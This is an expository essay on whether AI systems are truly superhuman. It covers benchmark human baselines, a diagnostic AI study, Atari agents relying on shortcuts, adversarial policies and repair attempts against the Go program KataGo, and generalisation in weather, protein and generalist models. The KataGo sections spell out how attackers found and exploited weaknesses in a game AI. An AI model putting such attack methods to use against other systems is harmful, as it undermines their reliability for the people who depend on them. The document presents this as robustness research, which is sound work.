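The rules of a game at least settle who won. In a language test, people have to write the answer key, recruit the human competitors and decide how to combine their answers. By 2023, language systems had overtaken the human baselines on several popular benchmarks, and some researchers considered the tasks solved. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, looked into where those baselines came from. ("NLU" is short for natural language understanding.)

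Their main example was SuperGLUE, where the best systems beat people on six of ten tasks. On most of the tasks, the systems answered the whole test, but people answered only a small sample of it. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the human baseline of 89.0% came from 100 questions, about 3% of the test. One of the leading systems scored 92.4%. With so small a sample, the human figure has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the system's lead could easily be due to chance.

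The benchmarks also differed in whether the human score measured a typical individual or a small group. For a task that asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, researchers averaged the scores of individual people, which lay between 79% and 82%. For most of the other tasks, they took a majority vote, usually among five people. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. People tend to get the same questions wrong, so the actual gain from voting would be smaller.

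Pay and time varied too. Workers on six tasks earned $23.75 an hour, while those on ReCoRD, a reading task, earned $3.60. Workers on SQuAD, another reading test, were advised to answer five questions in two minutes. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the machines' lead, which is plausible, though they did not test it by paying people more.

Some answer keys contain mistakes. For a question about what factors change the motion of an object, one key accepts "Mass of the object" but rejects "The object's mass". A machine can appear superhuman by learning to reproduce such mistakes. If 8% of the answers in a key are wrong, a person who makes no errors scores 92%, while a system trained on examples with the same mistakes may score 95%.

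These faults do not all apply to every task. On MultiRC, the task with the question about mass, the best system scored 7.8 points higher than people. Four people had answered the entire test, so the lead does not come from testing people on only a small part of it. But their pay is unknown, and they were wrong on 18.2% of judgements that required only a true or false answer. Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence either that the systems were superhuman or that people were still better.

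They recommend paying and training people properly, reporting who they were, and publishing each person's answers so that anyone can work out the best person's score as well as the average. The 2023 systems are long out of date, but most of these faults are in the human side of the comparison, so better models do not remove them.

### Diagnosing simulated patients

Microsoft used physicians working on difficult journal cases as the human baseline for its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The 2025 study and its 2026 follow-up in *Science* show how much a better baseline can change a result.

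Older tests of medical AI usually supplied all the facts of a case at once. Nori and colleagues instead turned 304 published cases into interactive exercises. A physician or an AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the physician or AI asks for. If they order a test that the original article did not cover, the Gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case. Another language model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

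MAI-DxO makes one general-purpose model play a panel of five doctors, without training a separate network. One doctor keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another chooses tests, a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful spending, and a fifth checks the panel's work. With OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, the most accurate version reached 85.5% accuracy in 2025. But o3 alone reached 78.6%, so most of the accuracy came from the general-purpose model. The panel did more to save money, since a cheaper version reached 79.9% with tests costing about $2,400 a case, compared with $7,850 for o3 alone.

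The follow-up added physicians who could use references, and a set of more typical cases from emergency departments. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced it in October. These are the results of both rounds, with the 2026 figures from EconoTimes:

| Cases and conditions | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult cases, 2025, no references for physicians | 85.5% | 19.9% | 4.3 |
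| Difficult cases, 2026, no references for physicians | 83% | 22% | 3.8 |
| Difficult cases, 2026, references for physicians | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
| Typical emergency cases, 2026 | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. That is true when the physicians have references. If they didn't, the system would be nearly four times as accurate, and on the emergency cases it is less than twice as accurate.

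Details of the 2025 study count against most attempts to explain away such a large lead. The AI probably didn't win just by ordering more tests, because its cheaper version spent less per case than the physicians, who averaged $2,963. Memorisation of published cases is also an unlikely explanation, since MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 newest ones, most of which came out after the models' training data ended. Lenient grading is unlikely too, because human doctors regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the automatic grader on only five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict.

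The physicians answered only the 56 newest cases, while the main AI results covered all 304. Declerck and colleagues found the same mismatch in SuperGLUE, but it matters little here because the AI systems tended to do better on those 56.

Other conditions may have hurt the physicians' performance. The researchers set no time limit but asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and the physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. They also worked through a text chat. Both sides got the same information, but text suits a language model, and the physicians could not see or hear the patient.

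The choice of people to compare the AI with matters more. All 21 physicians in the 2025 study were generalists, who would normally refer many of these patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that no single doctor could be expected to master the full range of cases, and ask whether the fair comparison is with an individual or a whole hospital team. The 2026 study did not include specialist teams either. An individual is the right comparison for a remote clinic with one general physician, while a team is the right one for a large hospital. On the difficult cases, this test could never show that an AI is better than the team that supplied the answer, because any disagreement with that team counts as a mistake.

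The results are good evidence that MAI-DxO finds the published diagnosis in simulated cases much more often than general physicians working alone, even when the physicians can look things up. They do not establish that it is superhuman at diagnosis in the strict sense. The journal cases also include no healthy patients, so the researchers could not measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses disease in healthy people.

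A separate study using data from emergency-room patients found a smaller gap. An OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The cases, model and scoring all differ from Microsoft's, so the difference in the gaps has no single obvious cause. The OpenAI model also worked only from text. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) notes that clinicians also have to attend to images, sounds and nonverbal cues.

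Besides naming the disease, a doctor has to list the possible conditions, called a differential diagnosis, partly to avoid overlooking a dangerous one. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reported on a study in *JAMA Network Open*, which found that current language models were highly accurate at the final diagnosis but worse at producing this list. MAI-DxO's designers assigned one member of the panel to keep such a list, but the benchmark graded only the final answer.

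Nobody yet knows whether MAI-DxO would help real patients. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' assessments. The study would test diagnosis outside a simulation, but a clinical trial would be needed to find out whether patients recover better.

### Tasks that nobody performs unaided

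For some tasks, there is no human performance worth measuring. A biochemist cannot work out the positions of a protein's atoms by reading its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold 2 demonstrated its accuracy in a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published. It competed against other programs, and the organisers compared its predictions with the laboratory measurements.

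The human-normalised score is undefined when people do no better than random guessing, because the formula divides by the human score minus the random score, which is then zero. A system can still be described as better than everyone at such a task, but so can a pocket calculator at arithmetic. Declerck and colleagues remark that outperforming people at arithmetic, or at tasks that demand a vast memory, is relatively easy.

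It is more informative to compare such a system with the tool it might replace. AlphaFold can predict a protein's structure in far less time and for far less money than a laboratory needs to measure it. Showing that the prediction is more accurate than the experiment is harder. When predictions are scored against the measured structure, any difference counts as an error in the prediction, even if the measurement is wrong. Only further evidence, such as a more precise measurement of the same protein, could show which was right.

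Weather forecasting is easier to judge because researchers can check forecasts against the weather that follows. They can compare a neural network's forecast with one from an older program that simulates the physics of the atmosphere. If the network's forecast is closer to what happened, the network is better than the older program at that forecast. Human forecasters already rely on such programs, so calling the network superhuman would add no information.

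## What happens when the task changes

A superhuman score measures a system's performance under test conditions, which are usually close to its training conditions. To find out how far the skill extends, researchers have changed the task slightly and retested trained systems without retraining them. The systems often perform poorly, even when the change makes the task easier for people.

### Distribution shift and shortcuts

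Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later meets. Training lowers the average error

R(θ) = Σ p(x) · ℓ(θ, x)

where p(x) is how often situation x occurs in training and ℓ(θ, x) is the network's error in that situation. If a situation never occurs, p(x) is zero, and the error there has no influence on the parameters. The network still produces an output for it, but only by applying parameters that suited other situations.

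A network trained on one set of data sometimes works well on another. The retinopathy detector learned from American and Indian photographs and was almost as accurate on French ones. A network works badly on new data when it relies on a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer in training but is not what the task is about.

The Atari game Pong is a well-studied example. Two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the first to reach 21 points wins, so the final margin lies between −21 and 21. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle stays close to the ball's height. An AI system learning the game can therefore return the ball by following either the ball or the opponent's paddle.

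A simplified player shows why training does not settle which. Suppose the player moves its paddle to the height

h = a·b + (1 − a)·e

where b is the ball's height, e is the opponent's and a is a number that training can adjust. As long as e equals b, h also equals b, whatever the value of a. Every value earns the same reward, so training has no reason to prefer a = 1, which means watching only the ball. If the opponent stops following the ball, the player misses by (1 − a) times the gap between them. With a = 0.2 and a gap of 50 pixels, it is 40 pixels off.

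*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) altered a game so that the opponent stood still after returning the ball. An agent trained on the normal game with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, won that game by an average of 16.0 points but lost the altered one by 12.6. A PPO agent trained on the altered game from the start won it by 18.1, so the change had not made the game too hard to learn. The few people who tried both versions did slightly better in the altered one.

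Inspecting the agent had not exposed the problem. Importance maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the ball and both paddles, so an observer could easily have concluded that the agent was tracking the ball. But the maps show only that an object affects the output, not how the network uses it. Only a change to the game revealed the shortcut.

### Catastrophic forgetting

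Retraining a network on the changed task can destroy its skill at the old one, a problem now known as catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, taught a small network sums that involved adding one, and then sums that involved adding two. As the network learned the second set, it quickly lost its ability to do the first.

Training a network on a new task can make it worse at an old one, even when it has only two parameters. Suppose the network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 2. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches w₁ = w₂ = 1. In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the correct output is 3. Because x₂ is zero, training on task B changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The network's output is now correct for task B, but for task A it is 4 instead of 2.

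The values w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would solve both tasks, so the network had enough capacity for both. Training on B alone does not penalize errors on A. Mixing examples of both tasks would lead to the joint solution, but developers would have to keep the old data and use computing power to train on it.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, tried to protect the old skill without replaying the old examples. While the network learns task B, their method minimises

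L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

where L_B is the error on task B, θ*ᵢ is the value of parameter i after task A, and Fᵢ estimates how much task A depends on that parameter. The number λ sets how strongly the method resists change. With it, one network could learn several Atari games in succession, although separate networks still scored higher.

### Easier games, lower scores

The altered Pong game belongs to a collection called HackAtari. The source code of the old Atari games is not public, so HackAtari changes the console's memory while a game is running. In Freeway, for instance, a chicken crosses a road, and ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars. Setting all ten to zero turns every car black.

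In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) expanded the collection to more than 220 variations and used it to compare agents with people on a much larger scale. Most earlier tests of this kind had made games harder, so a lower score could reflect the added difficulty. Blüml and colleagues mostly chose changes they expected to make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. For example, they stopped the cars in Freeway, removed the enemies from Seaquest and recoloured the player in Boxing.

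They tested six kinds of agent that learn from the pixels on the screen. Four were DQN, which in 2015 became the first algorithm to master many Atari games from pixels, and its descendants C51, MDQN and i-DQN. The other two were PPO and IMPALA, which uses a larger network. Each agent had trained on 200 million frames of the original version of a single game. They then ran it 30 times on the original and 30 times on each altered version, with no further training.

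The human players were paid volunteers rather than professional gamers. Each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for 15 minutes as a test, and then played one altered version for another 15 minutes. In all, 160 people completed the study, but the paper gives the number analysed as 128 in some places and 134 in another. Either way, each game had only about eight or nine players, so the human averages are rough.

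At the console's 60 frames a second, 200 million frames is about 39 days of continuous play. Fifteen minutes of practice is 54,000 frames, so an agent had about 3,700 times as much. Even if the human test on the original game counts as practice, the ratio is about 1,850.

These ratios overstate how fast people learn from scratch. The agents had only the pixels and the score, while the players had a lifetime of experience with moving objects, and many had presumably played other video games. The players also read a description of each game and its goal, and the Freeway instructions told them that the cars would be stopped.

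To compare changes across games, Blüml and colleagues subtracted the score of random play from every result:

change = [(altered − random on altered) − (original − random on original)] / |original − random on original|

A result of 0 means no change, and −100% means the agent has become no better than random play. In Pong, random play loses by 20.6 points in both versions. PPO's score fell from 18 to −15, a change of −85%. People improved from −15.2 to −12.2, a change of +55%, although they still lost heavily.

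People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where it rearranged the maze. IMPALA held up best of the six pixel-based agents, but it still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. These are some of the average scores, with the original game first:

| Game and change | People | IMPALA | PPO |
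|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | −15.2 → −12.2 | 9 → 6 | 18 → −15 |
| Freeway: cars stopped | 17.7 → 35.8 | 33 → 35 | 31 → 8 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 94 → −3 | 99 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 303 → 76 | 391 → 4 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 460 → 2,431 | 6,244 → 0 | 13,525 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 3,652 → 631 | 7,225 → 357 |
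| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 1,406 → 1,158 |

In Boxing, a new colour does not change how the game should be played, yet both agents went from winning almost every exchange to roughly breaking even, which is what random play achieves.

Part of the human improvement may come from extra practice, because everyone played the altered version last and the study had no group that kept playing the original. In Asterix, the change also seems to have made each item worth more points, which would inflate human scores too, since the score from random play rose from 219 to 2,063. Neither extra practice nor higher item values explains why the agents did worse.

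Blüml and colleagues also report that, across a wider set of 17 games, IMPALA's average on the altered versions stayed above the level of professional human testers because it started with such a large lead. In altered Breakout it lost about three quarters of its score, but the remaining 76 points are more than twice the professionals' 30.5.

That average uses the professionals' scores from the original games even for the altered ones, which no professional played. This is a weakness because the human standard should rise where a change makes a game easier. Comparison with the volunteers avoids this problem. By the raw scores, IMPALA beat the average volunteer on 12 of the 15 original games but on only five of the altered ones. Three of its ten losses on the altered games were narrow.

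The paper's title is therefore too sweeping if it refers to the level of play, since IMPALA still played altered Pong and Space Invaders far better than the volunteers did. The title is more accurate about adaptation, because people nearly always kept or improved their skill when the game became easier, while the agents usually lost much of theirs.

Blüml and colleagues attribute the losses to shortcuts, but the results from only some of the games directly support that explanation. In Kangaroo, agents seem to have a problem with exploration, though they may also use shortcuts. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey, but agents learn to collect points by punching monkeys instead. They score nothing when the monkeys are removed. In the 2024 study, a PPO agent trained from the start on the easier version without enemies also scored zero, because it never came across a reward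 to learn from.

The team also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions rather than raw pixels. New colours hardly affected them. The best agent, which chose its moves with decision trees, lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 games. Most gameplay changes still caused large losses, so giving an agent the right objects does not ensure that it learns the right relations between them.

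### How a weak player beats KataGo

KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero and is far stronger than any human in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) defeated it without changing the rules of Go, by training an opponent to find positions that KataGo handles badly.

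The attacker also used a network and a tree search, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than against itself. It could use KataGo's network to predict replies to its moves but had no access to that network's parameters. A network that starts with random parameters would lose every game to KataGo at full strength and learn little from the losses. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against early, weaker versions of KataGo first and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

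The first attack exploited the scoring rules. Under the rules KataGo trained with, a player doesn't score an area that contains enemy stones, even ones that are certain to die. The attacker left a few such stones in KataGo's territory and waited for KataGo to pass. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and won on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. With a simple rule against passing too early, KataGo won all 1,000 games of a new test.

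Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the protected version, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move.

More search helps KataGo, but the attacker still wins most games. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move, and a few thousand make it much stronger than the best people. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, 82% of 50 games with a million visits, and 72% of 50 games with ten million, though the 50-game samples leave a wide margin of error. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

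Training the attacker took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker did not become good at Go. It beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats, and Elo ratings cannot represent such a cycle.

Two other superhuman programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People were much better at transferring the trick. One member of the team, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, which would normally make a professional unbeatable.

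### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. This worked against the original attacker, which eventually lost all 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined this repair over a longer period and tried two others. Go seemed a promising game in which to build a successful defense because the programs are extremely strong, the attacker can make only legal moves, and people easily learn to defend against the ring.

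For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved KataGo. Only 18% of KataGo's training games in these rounds were against the attacker. The rest were ordinary self-play, which helped preserve its general skill at Go.

The third repair changed the type of network to test an explanation for the failure. KataGo and similar programs use convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small neighbouring patches. KataGo's developer suspected that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of an image directly.

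All three repairs failed against newly trained attackers. The last column gives the computing power used for the attack as a share of what went into the defended program, where Tseng and colleagues state it:

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attack's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | – |
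| Ring positions, May 2024 | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | – |
| Nine-round arms race | Final attacker of the race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% | under 5% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | – |

The repairs did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, the attack that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo had 65,536 visits. The separately trained attacker in the arms race almost stopped winning at 4,096 visits.

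In the gift attack, which does not involve a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating earlier positions. Its network's input shows which moves that rule forbids, so missing information cannot explain the mistake.

The transformer result is good evidence that convolutional networks are not the whole cause. It is less clear evidence about superhuman play, because *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, rates the transformer program "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore positions that all the copies misjudge in the same way.

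A mixture of the two designs may still help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 games supplied by Wang's team, the ring attack succeeded 70.44% of the time against a purely convolutional network and 23.91% of the time against the mixed one, which was also the stronger player. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and earlier repairs had also worked well until new attackers were trained against them.

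KataGo has since lost a match in a more ordinary way. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, according to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The extra stones gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start. He had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The report describes a cautious game in which he secured territory and avoided fights. The match suggests that the gap between KataGo and the best human is smaller than many people had assumed, but it doesn't show whether anyone has repaired the weakness to rings.

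### Narrow or only fragile?

A ring attack uses the normal board, rules and way of winning, so KataGo is still doing the task it was trained for. The defeats show a lack of robustness, meaning that its worst performance within the task is far below its average. They do not show that it covers fewer tasks than people thought, since it would be just as narrow if nobody could beat it at Go.

Self-play does little to close this gap. It improves results against the opponents seen in training, but worst-case performance depends on the most damaging opponent, however rare. If copies of KataGo almost never build large rings, they almost never lose games because of mistakes about rings.

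Attempts to repair KataGo connect its defeats more closely to narrowness. An amateur who understands the trick can defend against rings of any shape. KataGo learned to handle the many examples it trained on, but could be beaten again with a different size of ring or arrangement of stones inside it. Rings differ in many details that affect the fighting, including the number of free points around each group, so a defence that covers only familiar combinations leaves many others open. In Chollet's terms, KataGo generalises locally, with gaps even within the range of Go positions familiar to it.

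The comparison with people isn't entirely fair. Nobody has spent thousands of processor-days searching for positions that a Go master misjudges, and a human player can change approach after losing the first game, whereas KataGo's parameters stay fixed. But the search was needed only to discover the ring attack. People could then learn the attack and use it themselves, and amateurs beat the attacking program without any special preparation.

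A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggested that KataGo may almost have the right concepts, with one or two faults that further training could remove. Alternatively, the commenter wrote, it may misjudge so many kinds of position that a new attack will always be available. The results so far fall between these two possibilities. Another attack worked after every repair, but most of the reliable attacks were versions of the ring, and the gift attack became less effective as KataGo searched more.

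The post's title is too strong for most purposes. KataGo is superhuman at Go against opponents who play normally, but people who know the trick can beat it.

### Storms and molecules outside the training data

Scientific problems can expose a narrow system's limits without a deliberately designed test, because the cases that matter most are often unlike the available data. Neural networks that forecast the weather learn from a few decades of records, which contain very few of the most violent storms.

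In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a forecasting network called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data. For another, they removed every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above, leaving only those with sustained winds of up to about 177 kilometres an hour. They then tested the models on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, which had winds of at least 252 kilometres an hour.

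Both versions forecast the world's weather about equally well overall. But the version trained without strong storms could not forecast Category 5 cyclones, and its predictions stopped at about Category 2. The overall score did not reveal this because such storms are too rare to affect the average much. Forecasting a Category 5 cyclone as Category 2 would endanger people in its path.

The team also removed strong storms from the training data for only one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions retained some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that region. FourCastNet could therefore generalize from one ocean to another, but not from weak storms to strong ones.

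Physics-based forecasting programs have an advantage here because the equations for air and heat also apply to record-breaking weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared several leading neural networks with the main European physics-based model. The networks made larger errors than the physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast ranges, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record. The networks still do better on ordinary days.

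Chemistry has a similar problem. AlphaFold 3 and competing programs predict how a protein and a small molecule, such as a drug, fit together. In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) tested four such programs on 2,600 structures that laboratories released after the programs' training data ended. Because a new structure can closely resemble an old one, they also measured how similar each was to the training data.

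Accuracy fell as the similarity fell, and Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the programs largely memorise how molecules sit in known proteins. The weakness was greatest for molecules that the training data showed in only one kind of binding site, and the programs did somewhat better with molecules that bind to many different proteins. Drug developers usually care most about new combinations, so an average over all recent structures would overstate how useful the programs are to them.

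Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, changed the models' input, much as HackAtari changes a game. They took a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and replaced the amino acids in the binding site with glycine, the smallest amino acid. This removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place, but the models still put ATP in the same position. This suggests that their predictions relied on the protein's similarity to those in the training data rather than on whether ATP would bind.

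In the successes in both fields, the training data contained the important feature in varied surroundings, and the test put it in new ones. FourCastNet's training data included violent storms in another ocean, and the protein programs' data included the more versatile molecules in other binding sites. That variety does not guarantee success, since KataGo trained on many different rings and still lost to new ones.

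## Systems between narrow and general

The most direct way to widen a system's range is to train it on more varied tasks. This usually produces moderate generality, or competence across many related tasks but not across everything a person can learn. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of game-playing AI, distinguishes strong play within one game from transfer to another. Developers can reuse a training procedure for many games, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero, and still have a separate network for each. They can also train one network to play many games with the same parameters, but they still need to test whether it can play a game it has never seen.

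### One network for 604 tasks

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a single network called Gato on 604 tasks. Gato could chat, caption photographs, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, all with the same parameters.

Like a language model, Gato reads a sequence of tokens, small pieces of data in numbered form, and predicts the next one. Fragments of text are numbered from 0 to 31,999. Button presses in a game are already whole numbers, but a robot's joint movements vary continuously, so the team divided their range into 1,024 steps and numbered these from 32,000 to 33,023. Pictures are split into squares 16 pixels wide. A few seconds of robot work become one sequence of pictures, joint readings and actions, and Gato controls the robot by continuing the sequence.

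Training reduced the quantity

L(θ) = −Σ m_l · log p_θ(s_l | s_1, …, s_(l−1))

where s_l is the token at position l and p_θ is the probability that the network gives it after reading the earlier ones. The factor m_l is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. Gato therefore learned which action to take, but not what the camera would show next. To tell Gato which task it faces, the team starts the sequence with part of a successful demonstration.

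Gato's training data for the simulated tasks came from specialist programs that had learned those tasks by reinforcement learning. Gato learned to imitate these programs, so its breadth depended on a large collection of narrower systems.

Reed and colleagues scored Gato on each task on a scale where random play gets 0% and the specialist gets 100%. It passed 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. On Atari, it matched or beat the average human on 23 of 51 games, which the paper calls "super-human" in a very weak sense. Its replies in conversation were often superficial or wrong.

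The team also trained a network of the same size on the 51 Atari games alone, and it matched or beat the average human on 44 of them. Too little training seems unlikely to explain Gato's lower score, because the reported training figures imply that Gato went through its Atari recordings about 40 times. Limited capacity is a more plausible explanation, though the specialist network may have trained on Atari even more. Reed and colleagues expected a larger Gato to do better, but kept it small so that it could control a robot in real time.

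### Positive and negative transfer

Transfer is the effect of learning one task on performance at another. For tasks A and B, one can measure it as

transfer = (score on B after training on A and B) − (score on B after training on B alone)

with the same amount of practice on B in both cases. Transfer is positive if A helped and negative if it did harm.

Both kinds can arise because the tasks share parameters. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two errors. A small training step on task A changes the error on task B to about

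L_B(θ − ηg_A) ≈ L_B(θ) − η g_A · g_B

The product g_A · g_B comes from multiplying the matching entries of the two gradients and adding up the results. Practice on A also improves B if the product is positive, and makes B worse if it is negative.

Two tasks can help each other at one point in training and interfere at another. For example, in the earlier network with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, suppose task A has the input (1, 1) and the correct output 2, and task B has the input (1, 0) and the correct output 3. When both parameters are zero, both outputs are too low. If the error is half the squared difference, the dot product of the gradients is 6, so a step on either task helps the other. If practice on B then raises w₁ to 2.5, both outputs become 2.5, which is too high for A but still too low for B. The dot product is now −0.25, so a step that improves A makes B worse.

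Reed and colleagues looked for such effects by removing four tasks from the training data. They pre-trained a smaller version of Gato, with 364 million parameters, on different parts of the remaining data. They then fine-tuned each version on a few demonstrations of a removed task and compared it with a network that had no pre-training:

| Removed task | Pre-training on all other data | Pre-training on text and images only |
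|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Best result | No benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | Best result | Worse than no pre-training |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Helped, but no more than other tasks in that world | Helped |
| Boxing, on the Atari | Seemed worse than no pre-training | Seemed worse than no pre-training |

The pole and assembly tasks use no pictures, which would explain why training on photo captioning did not help with them. The apple task has fairly natural-looking pictures, so the same training helped. Reed and colleagues suspect that Boxing looked too different from everything else. This suggests that adding tasks widens a system's range most when the tasks have something in common.

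Transfer to the real robot was much more impressive. Every stacking demonstration in Gato's training data showed a red block going onto a blue one. The team took two hours and 45 minutes to record 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, then fine-tuned Gato on them. Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the new recordings succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato's fine-tuning also included some simulated demonstrations, which improved its result, so pre-training may not account for the whole gap.

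Gato still had the main limitation of a narrow system, as defined here, because it needed retraining for each of these new tasks. Reed and colleagues would have preferred to explain a new task with a demonstration in the prompt, but a useful demonstration was too long for Gato to process at once.

### Games that the system has not seen

Later game-playing agents trained on much more varied data. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a network that learned from 40,000 hours of video of people playing more than 1,000 games. Its developers extracted the players' actions from the videos automatically. In games it had not seen, its success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch. A rise from 25% to 38%, for example, would be a 52% improvement.

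The agent in *Game-TARS* (2025) played unfamiliar browser games at close to human level or better in most cases, and beat the other AI systems on almost all of the Doom maps its developers tried. The browser game scores are the best of at least five runs, which overstates the typical performance of an agent whose results vary. An agent that beats the human score in 30% of its runs has an 83% chance of beating it at least once in five runs.

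*D2E* (2025) also compares a generalist with specialists, but on a different task. The models infer from a recording of a game which keys the player pressed, so that other systems can learn from the recording. In Battlefield 6, a shooting game it was not trained on, the generalist got 63% of the keys right, which equalled or slightly beat the specialist. The game resembles other shooters in the training data, so this is an easier test than an unfamiliar kind of game would be.

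These agents generalise further than the Atari-playing agents that lost their skill when an opponent stood still. General-purpose language models have also become good at games without being built to play them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that the best models at first struggled to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire, but six months later were winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

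### What practice at one subject does for the others

Language models are hard to classify as narrow or general. They can take on new tasks without retraining, but developers also give them extensive further training in particular subjects. If practice at mathematics made a model better at planning or science, training in a few well-chosen subjects might be enough to produce broad ability. Otherwise, developers would have to train each ability separately.

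In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 openly available models that had received extra training in reasoning. They tested the models on mathematics, science questions, planning, programming and following instructions. Most of the models that improved at mathematics did not carry the gains over to other fields.

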